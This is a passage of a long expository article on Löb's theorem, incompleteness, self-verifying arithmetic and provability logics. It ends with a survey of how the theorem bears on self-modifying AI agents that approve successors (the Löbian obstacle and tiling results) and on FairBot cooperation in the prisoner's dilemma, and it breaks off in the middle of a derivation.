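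For programs in Python, the bound is well under 10,000. The textbook gives the example of a 3D film of the whole observable universe during its first billion years, at atomic resolution. It's implausible that a Python program of under 10 kilobytes could generate this film, but if none can, we can't prove that in ZFC.

PA can prove that *some* string has complexity greater than L, because there are more strings than programs of length up to L. But it can't prove this of any particular string. Rescher draws the same distinction between knowing that at least one thing has a property and knowing *which* thing has it.

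Learning can raise L. For example, we could add the axiom that a certain string s has complexity greater than a million. But this axiom contains s, which must be at least about a million digits long, so the program that lists the machine's theorems may grow by about as much as L does. However large L becomes, all but finitely many strings have complexity greater than L, and the machine can't prove this about any of them.

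### What share of the truths can a machine prove?

Chaitin hoped to explain unprovability more generally with his "heuristic principle" that a theory can't prove a theorem more complex than the theory itself. This is false if complexity means the length of the shortest program that outputs the theorem or the theory's axioms. PA proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n, and only finitely many of these theorems can have a complexity below any given limit, so some are more complex than PA.

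Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, tried to save the principle by subtracting a sentence's length from its complexity. They argued that in a sound theory of arithmetic, this difference has an upper limit for theorems, and that most long strings exceed it. They concluded that as n increases, the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero, while the probability that a string of length n is a true sentence stays above zero. If this were correct, any machine, however much it had learned, would be unable to prove almost all long truths.

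Salehi found a counterexample to the limit on theorems' complexity. For any sentence φ, ⊥ → φ is a theorem, because a contradiction implies everything. It is only slightly longer than φ and at most slightly less complex, so if sentences can be arbitrarily complex, theorems can be too. *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (2009) notes that the limit holds for all well-formed formulas. A limit that holds for all of them can't explain why some are unprovable.

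Salehi's example also refutes the result about shares. Suppose that ⊥ → φ is always m symbols longer than φ. Then there are at least as many theorems of length n + m as there are sentences of length n. If the share of true sentences that are theorems tended to zero as length increased, the number of sentences would have to grow by larger and larger factors each time the length increased by m. But an alphabet of Q symbols gives only Qⁿ strings of length n, so the number of sentences can't keep growing by factors greater than Qᵐ. The share of true sentences that the machine proves therefore does not tend to zero.

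The truths it can't prove don't become negligible either. If G is one of them, then G ∧ (⊥ → φ) is another, for every sentence φ, so the same counting argument applies.

Monroe (2023), in *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard*, proves a more informative version. He calls a string random if no program of at most half its length prints it. Nearly all long strings are random. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits but fewer than 2⁵¹ programs of at most 50, so fewer than one string in 500 trillion is nonrandom. By Chaitin's argument, a sound machine can't prove that any particular string is random if the string is long enough.

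In Monroe's notation, the sentence "x is random" is always c digits longer than x, so sentences of this form make up a share 2⁻ᶜ of all strings of a given length. When the length is large, nearly all of these sentences are true and the machine can't prove any of them. Because c depends on the notation and not on the machine, this minimum share of unprovable truths is the same for PA as for a much stronger theory in the same language. A stronger machine may prove longer sentences of this kind, but the same minimum applies at greater lengths.

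The figure depends on writing strings in binary. The original language of arithmetic writes 2 as SS0, so a number with 100 binary digits can take more than 10³⁰ symbols. In that notation, sentences about random strings become extremely rare.

Measuring how much a machine knows with a single whole number would avoid this dependence on notation. But Salehi shows that any such measure that satisfies Chaitin's principle gives the same value to infinitely many different theories of arithmetic.

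### Learning something false

PA + □⊥, the machine that believes that PA is inconsistent, decides more sentences than PA does. It also has more true beliefs, because it keeps all of PA's and adds others, such as "PA is inconsistent or PH is true". If knowledge is true belief, the machine loses no knowledge by adopting the false axiom.

But its beliefs are less reliable. Whenever PA proves that a program halts, the program does halt. PA + □⊥ proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will halt, which is false.

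The false axiom also makes it harder to learn the truth. We can add the consistency of PA to PA as an axiom, but if we add it to PA + □⊥, the result is inconsistent.

Rescher distinguishes ignorance, the lack of a true belief, from error, the holding of a false one. He thinks error is usually worse, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's "Ignorance is preferable to error". By his definitions, PA + □⊥ is more mistaken than PA but not more ignorant. It would be more ignorant only if we counted false beliefs as a kind of ignorance.

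### A machine that vouches for itself

T₁ has an axiom stating that PA is consistent. Suppose we instead add to PA the axiom "T* is consistent", where T* is the resulting theory. The diagonal lemma lets us write such an axiom despite the apparent circularity. T* proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. The new axiom is false even though PA is consistent, because it is about a theory that includes the axiom itself.

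In 2010, Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz found a proof of Gödel's second theorem that shows how T* reaches a contradiction. Let L be the number that Chaitin's argument gives for T*, and call a number *complex* if no program of length up to L prints it. Let N − 1 be the number of programs of length up to L. These programs can print at most N − 1 different numbers, so T* can prove by counting that at least one of the numbers from 1 to N is complex.

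If exactly one of them were complex, short programs would eventually print all the others. T* could verify this and prove, by elimination, that the remaining number is complex. But by Chaitin's theorem, a consistent T* can't prove that any particular number is complex. T* can prove each step of this argument, and it can also prove its own consistency, so it proves that at least two of the numbers are complex. The same reasoning then rules out exactly two, then exactly three, and so on. After N steps, T* has proved that more than N of the N numbers are complex, which is a contradiction.

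T₁, T₂ and so on take these steps one at a time. If L is large enough for, say, the first thousand of these theories, PA proves that at least one of the numbers is complex, T₁ proves that at least two are, and T₂ proves that at least three are. Each theory adds only the assumption that the one before it is consistent, so it can take only one more step.

Gödel made a related point about people in his 1951 lecture, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* quotes. He argued that people contradict themselves if they claim to see with certainty that all the axioms of a particular system are correct and that the system contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, which the system can't prove.

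Since T* is inconsistent, it proves every sentence and leaves none undecided. If we measured ignorance by the number of undecided sentences, T* would be the least ignorant machine possible, so this measure makes sense only for consistent machines.

### Theorems and choices of measure

We can determine mathematically how learning affects a machine's proofs, but in several cases we still have to decide whether to call the result ignorance.

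| What we count | Effect of learning | What depends on our choice |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided sentences in a fixed language | They never increase | Nothing, if the machine stays consistent |
| Provable statements about its own limits | Induction adds some | Whether awareness of a limit counts as ignorance |
| Consistency statements it can't prove | Some always remain | Nothing, but this is not growth |
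| Undecided sentences in a richer language | They can go from none to infinitely many | Whether questions it could not pose before count |
| Share of long truths it can't prove | It never rises in a fixed language | The notation, which affects the size of the share |
| False beliefs | A false axiom adds some | Whether error counts as ignorance |

Marchal's bet is most plausible for a learner that acquires new concepts, if we measure its ignorance by the questions it can pose but not answer. Whether its ignorance grows faster than its knowledge depends on how many new questions each concept lets it pose and how many of those it can answer. Neither Löb's theorem nor GL determines those numbers.

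## Can a machine avoid Löb's theorem and still reason about itself?

Adding axioms does not let a consistent machine prove its own consistency. T₁ proves that PA is consistent but not that T₁ is, and T*, which has its own consistency as an axiom, is inconsistent. Logicians have therefore tried changing the assumptions of Löb's proof. The proof assumes enough arithmetic to construct the fixed point L, and a notion of provability that satisfies necessitation, distribution and internal necessitation.

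Dropping distribution or internal necessitation can't give a machine complete self-trust. Suppose a machine proves □P → P for every sentence P, and let G be its Gödel sentence, so that it also proves G ↔ ¬□G. It then proves each of these:

1. □G → G, by self-trust.
2. □G → ¬□G, from line 1, because G implies ¬□G.
3. ¬□G, from line 2.
4. G, from line 3.
5. □G, from line 4 by necessitation, which contradicts line 3.

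This argument uses only the fixed point and necessitation, and any program with enough arithmetic to check its own proofs has both. Such a program may still prove some self-trust statements that Löb's theorem would rule out, including its own consistency.

### Arithmetic without multiplication

Dan Willard, an American computer scientist and logician, published the first of his *self-verifying* systems in 1993 and surveyed later ones in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011). Like T*, each of these systems has an axiom stating that the system itself, including that axiom, is consistent, but in Willard's systems, unlike in T*, the axiom is true.

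Willard's basic operations include subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the number they start from. His systems can express x × y = z using division, but they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Starting from 2, doubling n times by addition gives a number with about n binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with about 2ⁿ. With multiplication, a short proof can therefore establish that there are numbers far larger than the proof's own code, which it can't do with addition alone.

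The self-referential axiom is safe for roughly this reason. Suppose the system proved a contradiction, and let p be the smallest code of such a proof. The proof coded by p can deal only with numbers below p. None of those numbers codes a proof of a contradiction, so the consistency axiom is true of all of them. The other axioms are true of them too. A proof whose axioms are all true of the numbers it deals with can't end in a contradiction.

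Some systems that prove that every two numbers have a sum can also prove their own consistency, but only if "proof" means a proof without modus ponens. Removing modus ponens from a proof can make it enormously longer, so these systems can't prove distribution. To prove its consistency for ordinary proofs, one of Willard's systems must also give up proving that every two numbers have a sum. In some later work, such as *On How the Introducing of a New θ Function Symbol* (2016), Willard looks for systems that can prove fragments of their consistency for ordinary proofs.

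Willard's systems can still include a version of every theorem of PA of the form "every number passes this check", but they lack theorems stating that large numbers exist. A machine using such a system could prove its own consistency, but not that a program for squaring numbers always gives an answer.

### Changing what counts as a proof

We can also keep all of PA and change the formula for "provable". *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a simple example, "P is provable and P is not the sentence 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, this formula picks out exactly PA's theorems, and PA proves immediately that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense. Kreisel's reply to Henkin uses the same trick.

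A *Rosser proof* of P is a proof of P for which no proof of ¬P has an equal or smaller code. We write □ᴿP for "P has a Rosser proof". If PA is consistent, no theorem has a disproof, so every proof is a Rosser proof.

PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥. It has a proof of ¬⊥ with code q, so a proof of ⊥ whose code is q or greater would not be a Rosser proof. PA can also prove that no number below q codes a proof of ⊥.

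The table shows which condition fails for each of three alternatives to the standard formula. The middle one comes from Feferman's work of 1960.

| What counts as provable | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| P is a theorem other than 0 = 1 | Distribution |
| P follows from PA's axioms, taken in order for as long as they stay consistent | Internal necessitation |
| P has a Rosser proof | Distribution, internal necessitation or both |

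How we code proofs determines whether Rosser provability fails distribution, internal necessitation or both. Kurahashi (2019) explains in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* that no version satisfies both conditions, because Löb's theorem would then apply and PA could not prove ¬□ᴿ⊥. Toshiyasu Arai constructed one version that satisfies distribution and another that satisfies internal necessitation, while David Guaspari and Solovay found versions that satisfy neither.

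*An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) includes an exercise on why internal necessitation can be expected to fail. If P has a Rosser proof, PA can verify this, so there is an ordinary proof of □ᴿP. But to show that □ᴿP has a Rosser proof, PA must rule out an earlier proof of ¬□ᴿP, and in general it can't do this without assuming its own consistency.

Kurahashi also constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy the conditions Hilbert and Bernays used in 1939, although PA still proves ¬□ᴿ⊥. Those conditions guarantee only that PA can't prove the stronger statement that no sentence is provable together with its negation. PA proves the two statements equivalent for standard provability, but it may not for Rosser provability.

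□ᴿ may not express what we mean by proof. It describes a machine that withholds a sentence if it has already proved the negation. Such a machine never asserts ⊥, but only because it filters its output. Heck (2019) points out in a mailing-list post, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, that Robinson arithmetic can prove the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories. Such a theory only has to prove 0 ≠ 1 before it proves 0 = 1. A proof of ¬□ᴿ⊥ therefore gives us no reason to trust the axioms.

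The philosopher Michael Detlefsen questioned whether the three conditions are essential to the notion of provability. Even if they are not, the argument with G still applies, because □ᴿ satisfies necessitation and has fixed points, so PA can't prove □ᴿP → P for every P.

### One proof at a time

PA comes closer to full self-trust if we name the proof. Let n:P mean "n codes a proof of P". For every particular number n and every sentence P, PA proves

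n:P → P.

For each number n, PA proves the conditional "if n codes a proof of P, then P". If n does code a proof of P, then P is a theorem of PA, and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't, and the conditional holds because its "if" part is false. Gödel suggested this principle, *explicit reflection*, in a 1938 lecture.

Let P be the Paris–Harrington statement PH, which PA does not prove. For each ordinary number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of PH, so it also proves n:PH → PH. But □PH → PH means "if some number codes a proof of PH, then PH". To prove that, PA would need a single argument covering every number, which checking numbers one by one does not provide. The nonstandard model in which □PH is true and PH is false satisfies all the individual conditionals, because no ordinary number codes the spurious proof in that model.

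PA even proves that it can prove all the individual conditionals. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Feferman with showing that PA proves "for every n, PA proves n:P → P". This still doesn't give □P → P. Getting from "PA proves each of these" to "each of these is true" requires the assumption that what PA proves is true, which is what needed justifying in the first place.

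### The logic of proofs

In the 1990s Sergei Artemov, a logician now at the City University of New York, developed explicit reflection into a *logic of proofs*, called LP. In place of □P ("there is a proof of P"), it has formulas t:P, where the term t describes a proof. Its main axioms, besides those of propositional logic, are:

- t:P → P
- s:(P → Q) → (t:P → (s·t):Q)
- t:P → !t:(t:P)
- s:P → (s+t):P, and t:P → (s+t):P

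The term s·t stands for the proof we get by applying modus ponens to the conclusions of s and t. The term !t stands for a proof that t is correct, and s+t for a proof that contains both s and t. LP also has constants for proofs of its own axioms.

These axioms resemble those of S4, the logic of knowledge with Kp → p and Kp → KKp. In his 1933 paper on intuitionistic logic, Gödel treated the □ of S4 as a kind of provability, though not provability in PA. Artemov proved that we can replace the boxes in any theorem of S4 with suitable proof terms and get a theorem of LP. S4 therefore describes PA's proofs, provided we keep track of which proof each box refers to.

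The argument with G shows how LP avoids a contradiction. For any number n, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D for which PA proves D ↔ ¬(n:D), so D is true exactly when n does not code a proof of D. By explicit reflection, n:D implies D, which implies ¬(n:D). PA therefore proves ¬(n:D), and hence D. This is consistent because the proof of D has a code other than n. If PA proved reflection for □, the same argument would give a contradiction, because □ covers every proof of D.

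A machine that reasons in this way can accept the conclusion of any specific proof it can identify, but it can't express in a single sentence of LP that all its proofs have true conclusions.

### Consistency as a scheme

Artemov first argued in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that explicit proofs also let PA prove its own consistency. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of ⊥". The usual consistency statement, ¬□⊥, amounts to ∀x C(x). In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov claims that David Hilbert, who wanted to secure mathematics by proving it consistent, instead treated consistency as the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves each C(n) by checking n.

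Artemov asks for more than that. He requires a *selector*, a function s that calculates a proof of C(n) from n, and a proof in PA that the selector always works:

∀x (s(x) codes a proof of C(x)).

In 2021 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi gave Artemov the example of T_ω, the theory that combines PA with the consistency statements of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Any derivation in T_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a derivation in some Tₙ. The consistency of Tₙ is an axiom of T_ω, so the derivation does not end in ⊥. Vardi asked what was wrong with this argument as a proof in T_ω that T_ω is consistent, and Artemov answered that nothing was. The argument doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem because it does not prove the single sentence that expresses T_ω's consistency.

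For PA, the selector uses restricted definitions of truth. Any derivation contains only finitely many formulas, so their complexity has a limit, and PA can define truth for formulas up to that limit. PA then proves that the axioms in the derivation are true, that each step preserves truth and that ⊥ is not true, so the derivation does not end in ⊥. Longer derivations may need definitions that cover more complex formulas, and by Tarski's theorem no single definition in PA covers all formulas. Grobner extends the method to ZF by picking out the finitely many axioms a derivation uses and having ZF prove them consistent.

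The mathematics is correct, but logicians disagree about whether it is a proof of consistency. Heck objects that even an inconsistent theory can have a selector of this kind. Given n, the selector checks whether n codes a proof of ⊥. If n doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof of C(n). If n does, the selector extends that proof of ⊥ by a few lines to derive C(n), since everything follows from a contradiction. A fragment of PA can prove that this method works for every theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, even PA with 0 = 1 as an axiom.

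Artemov agrees that this selector proves the scheme, but he calls the resulting proofs "fake" because they would not show that n is harmless. He requires the selector to come from a genuine informal argument for consistency. Riki Heck replied that the informal argument in Artemov's paper establishes only the informal version of the same weak statement. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov answers that the usual account also depends on an informal judgement to justify choosing ¬□⊥ over Rosser's ¬□ᴿ⊥. This is a fair point, but it doesn't make the scheme stronger.

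Gadsby's results show how little the scheme requires. Suppose that a calculation can check whether F(n) holds. Then PA has a selector proof of F exactly when it proves

¬□⊥ → ∀x F(x).

If F is C, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". Gadsby adds that a selector obtained this way may not meet Artemov's informal requirement.

The equivalence also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of T₁, the theory formed by adding to PA the statement that PA is consistent. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found this limit independently in 2019. Such a proof would require PA to prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, which GL does not prove.

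Artemov prefers the scheme mainly because he thinks ∀x C(x) is too strong. In a nonstandard model, ∀x also covers extra elements that don't correspond to real derivations. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), he argues that PA can therefore fail to prove the formula without failing to prove consistency. But ∀x C(x) is a sentence about the natural numbers and is true exactly when PA is consistent. Nonstandard models also affect every other general statement that PA leaves undecided. PH has a selector proof in PA too, so if selector proofs count as proofs, we should also say that PA proves PH. That would change the meaning of "PA proves" without showing that PA can do anything new.

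Artemov also claims that his result removes a barrier to self-verifying AI and undercuts the argument of Lucas and Penrose. The result seems to do little to justify a machine's trust in itself. A machine can already check any derivation it has by seeing whether the last line is ⊥. It needs a guarantee about the derivations it has not seen. The selector proof shows that each C(n) has a proof, but to conclude that every C(n) is true, the machine would again have to trust its own proofs.

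The fact behind Artemov's method is more useful: for any finite list of PA's axioms, PA proves "if P follows from these axioms, then P" for every sentence P. Every PA proof uses only finitely many axioms, but no finite list includes all the axioms that later proofs might use. Gadsby also showed that if PA can prove that all the proofs chosen by a selector use only axioms from one finite list, it can prove ∀x F(x) outright. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove this about any selector for its own consistency.

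Another option is to change the underlying logic. According to Artemov, Bryan Ford did this in 2026 with a *grounded arithmetic* that does not assume every sentence is either true or false. To derive a consistency statement, Ford adds a rule of inference that makes the system strictly stronger.

### Giving up introspection

Logicians who study knowledge and belief usually start from general principles instead of arithmetic. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) asks what happens to their standard systems if an agent can also reason about self-referential sentences. He assumes that for any sentence P there is a sentence L equivalent to □L → P, where □ stands for the agent's knowledge K or belief B.

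He considers four systems, all with distribution and necessitation. Three of them deal with either knowledge or belief alone, and they differ in their other axioms:

| System | Usual subject | Other axioms |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | Knowledge | Kp → p, Kp → KKp |
| S5 | Knowledge | Kp → p, ¬Kp → K¬Kp |
| KD45 | Belief | ¬B⊥, Bp → BBp, ¬Bp → B¬Bp |

Positive introspection, Kp → KKp, also follows from the axioms of S5. All three systems therefore satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem once we add the sentences L. In S4 and S5, necessitation turns Kp → p into K(Kp → p), so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every p, including falsehoods. In KD45, necessitation turns the axiom ¬B⊥ into B¬B⊥, so the agent believes it is consistent. Like the type 4 visitor to Smullyan's island, it therefore comes to believe ⊥, which contradicts the axiom. The fourth system, by Kraus and Lehmann, combines S5 for knowledge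 with a logic of belief in which ¬B⊥ and Bp → BBp hold, so it has both problems.

Ahrenbach could have kept introspection and given up Kp → p, but he won't allow knowledge of falsehoods. He gives up positive introspection instead, for both knowledge and belief, along with negative introspection. His two replacement logics have the same axioms except for one condition that links belief to knowledge:

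- *Reasonable Belief*, Bp → ¬B¬Kp: if the agent believes p, it does not believe that it fails to know p.
- *Supported Belief*, Bp → ¬K¬Kp: if the agent believes p, it does not know that it fails to know p.

Supported Belief is the weaker condition, because knowledge implies belief in both logics. The drawback of both is that an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it, and know something without knowing that it knows it. PA doesn't have this drawback, because whenever it proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in PA.

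More seriously, neither logic achieves its aim. Both keep Kp → p and necessitation for K, and the argument with G needs only these and a fixed point. Ahrenbach's sentence L is such a fixed point, because it is equivalent to ¬KL when P is ⊥. The resulting contradiction is a form of the knower paradox, and its derivation doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach shows that his logics block the standard proof of Löb's theorem, but they are still inconsistent for the reflective agents he has in mind.

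Giving up positive introspection does help for belief alone. In a model with two worlds, where each can access only the other and L is true at only one, L ↔ ¬BL is true at both. ¬B⊥ is also true at both, because each world can access a world. Bp → BBp fails in this model, as it has to.

An agent whose knowledge satisfies Kp → p must give up either necessitation or the fixed points that lead to contradiction. PA's knowledge, in the sense of true belief, gives up the fixed points, which is how it can satisfy all of S4. Ahrenbach would object that human-like agents can understand such sentences, and he points out that logics of knowledge already include self-reference in *common knowledge*. A fact p is common knowledge if p is true and everyone knows that p is common knowledge. But this self-reference is harmless, because S5 with common knowledge has ordinary possible-worlds models and is therefore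 consistent. The contradiction comes from sentences like L, which are true only if the agent does not know them.

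## How has Löb's theorem been used in work on AI agents?

An AI agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent to take over its work, has to decide whether to trust the result. If the agent relies on proofs, Löb's theorem limits what it can approve. But two programs that read each other's code can use the theorem to cooperate where game theory would normally predict that they won't. Much of the work on both topics came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California.

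### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem of trust in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A *tiling* agent approves building agents very similar to itself, which do the same, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved, in some theory T, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory but finds proofs much faster. The agent might reason like this:

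1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code. But line 2 is a self-trust statement, □P → P, where P is "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove line 2 for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. If it could prove line 2 for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

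If T is sound, line 2 is true and the successor is as safe as the agent that built it. The obstacle is only that the agent can't prove this.

The agent could instead check each of the successor's actions, if it could predict them. In *Seeking Collaborators*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski points out that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can anticipate, but that anticipating every action is unrealistic. A successor is useful because it will find proofs that its builder hasn't found. MIRI researchers use the term *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about an agent whose exact actions you can't predict.

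### Successors with weaker theories

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let U₀ be PA, and let each later theory be the previous one plus the axioms □P → P for every sentence P, where □ means provability in the previous theory. An agent that uses U₅ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses U₄, which can approve a successor that uses U₃, and so on.

After five generations, the agent uses PA and can't approve another agent that uses PA. It can approve one that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, because PA proves every self-trust statement about such a fragment. But each successor must then use a weaker fragment than the agent before it.

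Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end of the sequence. If we combine all the theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … into U_ω, an agent that uses U_ω can approve a successor that uses any Uₙ, but n must then fall with each generation until it reaches 0. The same happens at larger ordinals, because no sequence of ordinals decreases forever. Alexander's series of machines that know one another to be truthful has the same limit. Each generation also loses some mathematical ability, although the purpose of building a successor is usually to gain some.

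### Chocolate and successors

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the problem to a puzzle. A program X has to answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a *winner* if it accepts the chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise, X is a *loser*.

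All the programs in this table accept the chocolate. They differ in which successors they accept.

| X accepts Y if | Does X accept itself? | Is X a winner? |
|---|---|---|
| (never) | No | Yes |
| Y has the same source code as X | Yes | Yes |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | No | Yes |
| PA proves that if X is a winner, so is Y | Yes | No |
| PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | Yes |

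The program that accepts only exact copies can never improve. A program X that accepts provable winners seems better, but it runs into the Löbian obstacle. To accept itself, X needs a proof in PA that it is a winner. Let N be a program that refuses chocolate, so PA proves that N is a loser. If PA proved that X is a winner, it would also prove that X doesn't accept N, and therefore that PA doesn't prove "N is a winner". But if PA is consistent, it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA, so X can't accept itself.

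A program X that accepts any program Y for which PA proves "if X is a winner, so is Y" will accept every program, including losers. Call the quoted sentence q, and suppose that X accepts Y. If Y is a winner, q is true. If Y is a loser, then X has accepted a loser, so X is a loser too, and q is again true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □q → q. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves q, so X accepts Y, whichever program Y is.

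For the program in the last row, losing in one step means refusing chocolate, losing in two steps means accepting a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X can't lose in one step. So if PA is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step, which means X can't lose in two steps, and so on. We assume that PA is sound, but X doesn't have to prove it.

Benja Fallenstein, another researcher at MIRI, had already found a remedy that counts steps, called *parametric polymorphism*. In a simplified version, we add to PA a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. The new theory, V, has for every formula A(x) the axiom

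κ > 0 → (□A(κ) → A(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in V itself. So if V proves something about κ, it can conclude the same thing about κ − 1.

Now let X accept Y if V proves that Y can't lose within κ steps. V also proves that X can't lose within κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, X accepts the chocolate, and for any successor Y that it accepts, the new axiom guarantees that Y can't lose within κ − 1 steps. So X accepts itself.

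The axioms are safe because V's theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If V's theorems are true when κ is n, the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are V's theorems. X is therefore a winner. But V can't prove that κ is greater than 0, since it would then prove its own consistency. X can prove that it is safe for κ steps, but it can't prove that κ is at least 1.

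### Proving that there will be a proof

In May 2025 James Payor, who also works on the theory of AI agents, published a simpler solution in *Working through a small tiling result*. It changes what the agent has to prove about a successor. A program is *certified* if it accepts the chocolate and, for every successor Y that it accepts, PA proves that Y is certified. The definition is circular, but it refers to itself only inside a box, so the diagonal lemma can supply a suitable formula.

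Let X accept Y if PA proves that Y is certified. X is then certified if, for every Y, PA proves that Y is certified whenever it proves that Y is certified. This is a tautology, so PA proves that X is certified, and X accepts itself. If PA is sound, X is also a winner.

X accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. It also accepts the program that accepts only provable winners, although that program could not accept itself. A commenter on the post worried that the circular definition might have many solutions, and that agents using different solutions would not trust each other. He withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent, as it does for the fixed points in GL.

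Payor calls the solution brittle. Suppose a program accepts Y if PA proves that PA *proves* that Y is certified. If PA is sound, this program is a winner. But to accept it, X would need a proof that □□P → □P for every Y, where P is "Y is certified". If Y refuses chocolate, P is refutable, so PA would have to prove □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □⊥, which is false.

The result therefore doesn't give the agent any trust in PA. As with Artemov's selectors, PA proves that a proof will exist in each case, but someone else has to supply the assumption that what PA proves is true. An agent's designers could supply it. Payor regards Löbian difficulties as a sign that current formalisms don't represent self-knowledge properly.

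### Do agents need proofs?

People trust their doctors and their own memories without proof, so the obstacle may come only from demanding proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile.

Demski explains the difference in *Comparing Payor and Löb*, a post from November 2025. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only when it proves P. But someone can think "my opinion about P is very probably accurate" while thinking that P is very probably false. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 2% chance can be very confident in her forecasts, including any future forecast that rain is likely.

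Some difficulties with self-reference remain even when an agent uses probabilities. One example is the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 50%". An agent that always knows its own exact probabilities, and gives probability 1 to what it knows to be true, can't consistently assign this sentence any probability. If it assigns less than 50%, it knows the sentence is true and should assign 1. If it assigns 50% or more, it knows the sentence is false and should assign 0.

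Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI dealt with this in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as it calculates more. The probabilities act as prices in a market where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. No trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For sentences like the one above, each about its own day's probability, the price settles so close to 50% that traders can't profit from knowing which side of 50% it is on.

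A logical inductor also comes to trust its future self. Roughly, if it supposes that its probability for a sentence will be above 70% on some later day, it now gives the sentence a probability of at least 70%. This holds only approximately and in the long run. In a comment on *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor notes that an inductor's bad judgements must be limited over infinite time, but this doesn't ensure good judgement on any particular day. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, there is also a limited tiling result for logical inductors.

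Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received any information. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes the main theorem, which is that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its initial probabilities are coherent and it is logically omniscient. Omniscience is a strong assumption, because a logically omniscient agent has nothing to gain from a successor that finds proofs faster. The same work tries to replace it with a weaker condition, that a learning agent's errors average out to zero over time.

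Defenders of proof reply that small risks add up. If an agent modifies itself a million times, and each change has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, we should expect about 100 failures. A commenter on Payor's post suggested avoiding this by demanding more certainty each time. If the risk is 0.5% for the first change and halves with each change after that, the total never reaches 1%. Payor agreed that a realistic agent may need high probability instead of proof, but he asked what reason it would have to trust the probabilities. An agent that relies on PA also has to trust PA's axioms, so that question doesn't favour proof.

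### Two programs that can read each other

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. This table gives the payoffs, with yours first:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you gain 1 by defecting. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2.

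Now suppose that the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered the idea in 2004. No other program can exploit it, but if we add a comment to the code of one of two copies, both will defect. Simulating the opponent also fails, because if the opponent does the same, neither simulation finishes.

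*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots do against each other. Each cooperates only if PA proves that the other will, so we might expect both proof searches to fail.

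In fact both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Let a be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and b "the second cooperates with the first". The programs may differ in every detail of their code, as long as PA proves a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. PA then proves each of these lines:

1. □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b), by necessitation and distribution.
2. (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b), by the definition of FairBot.
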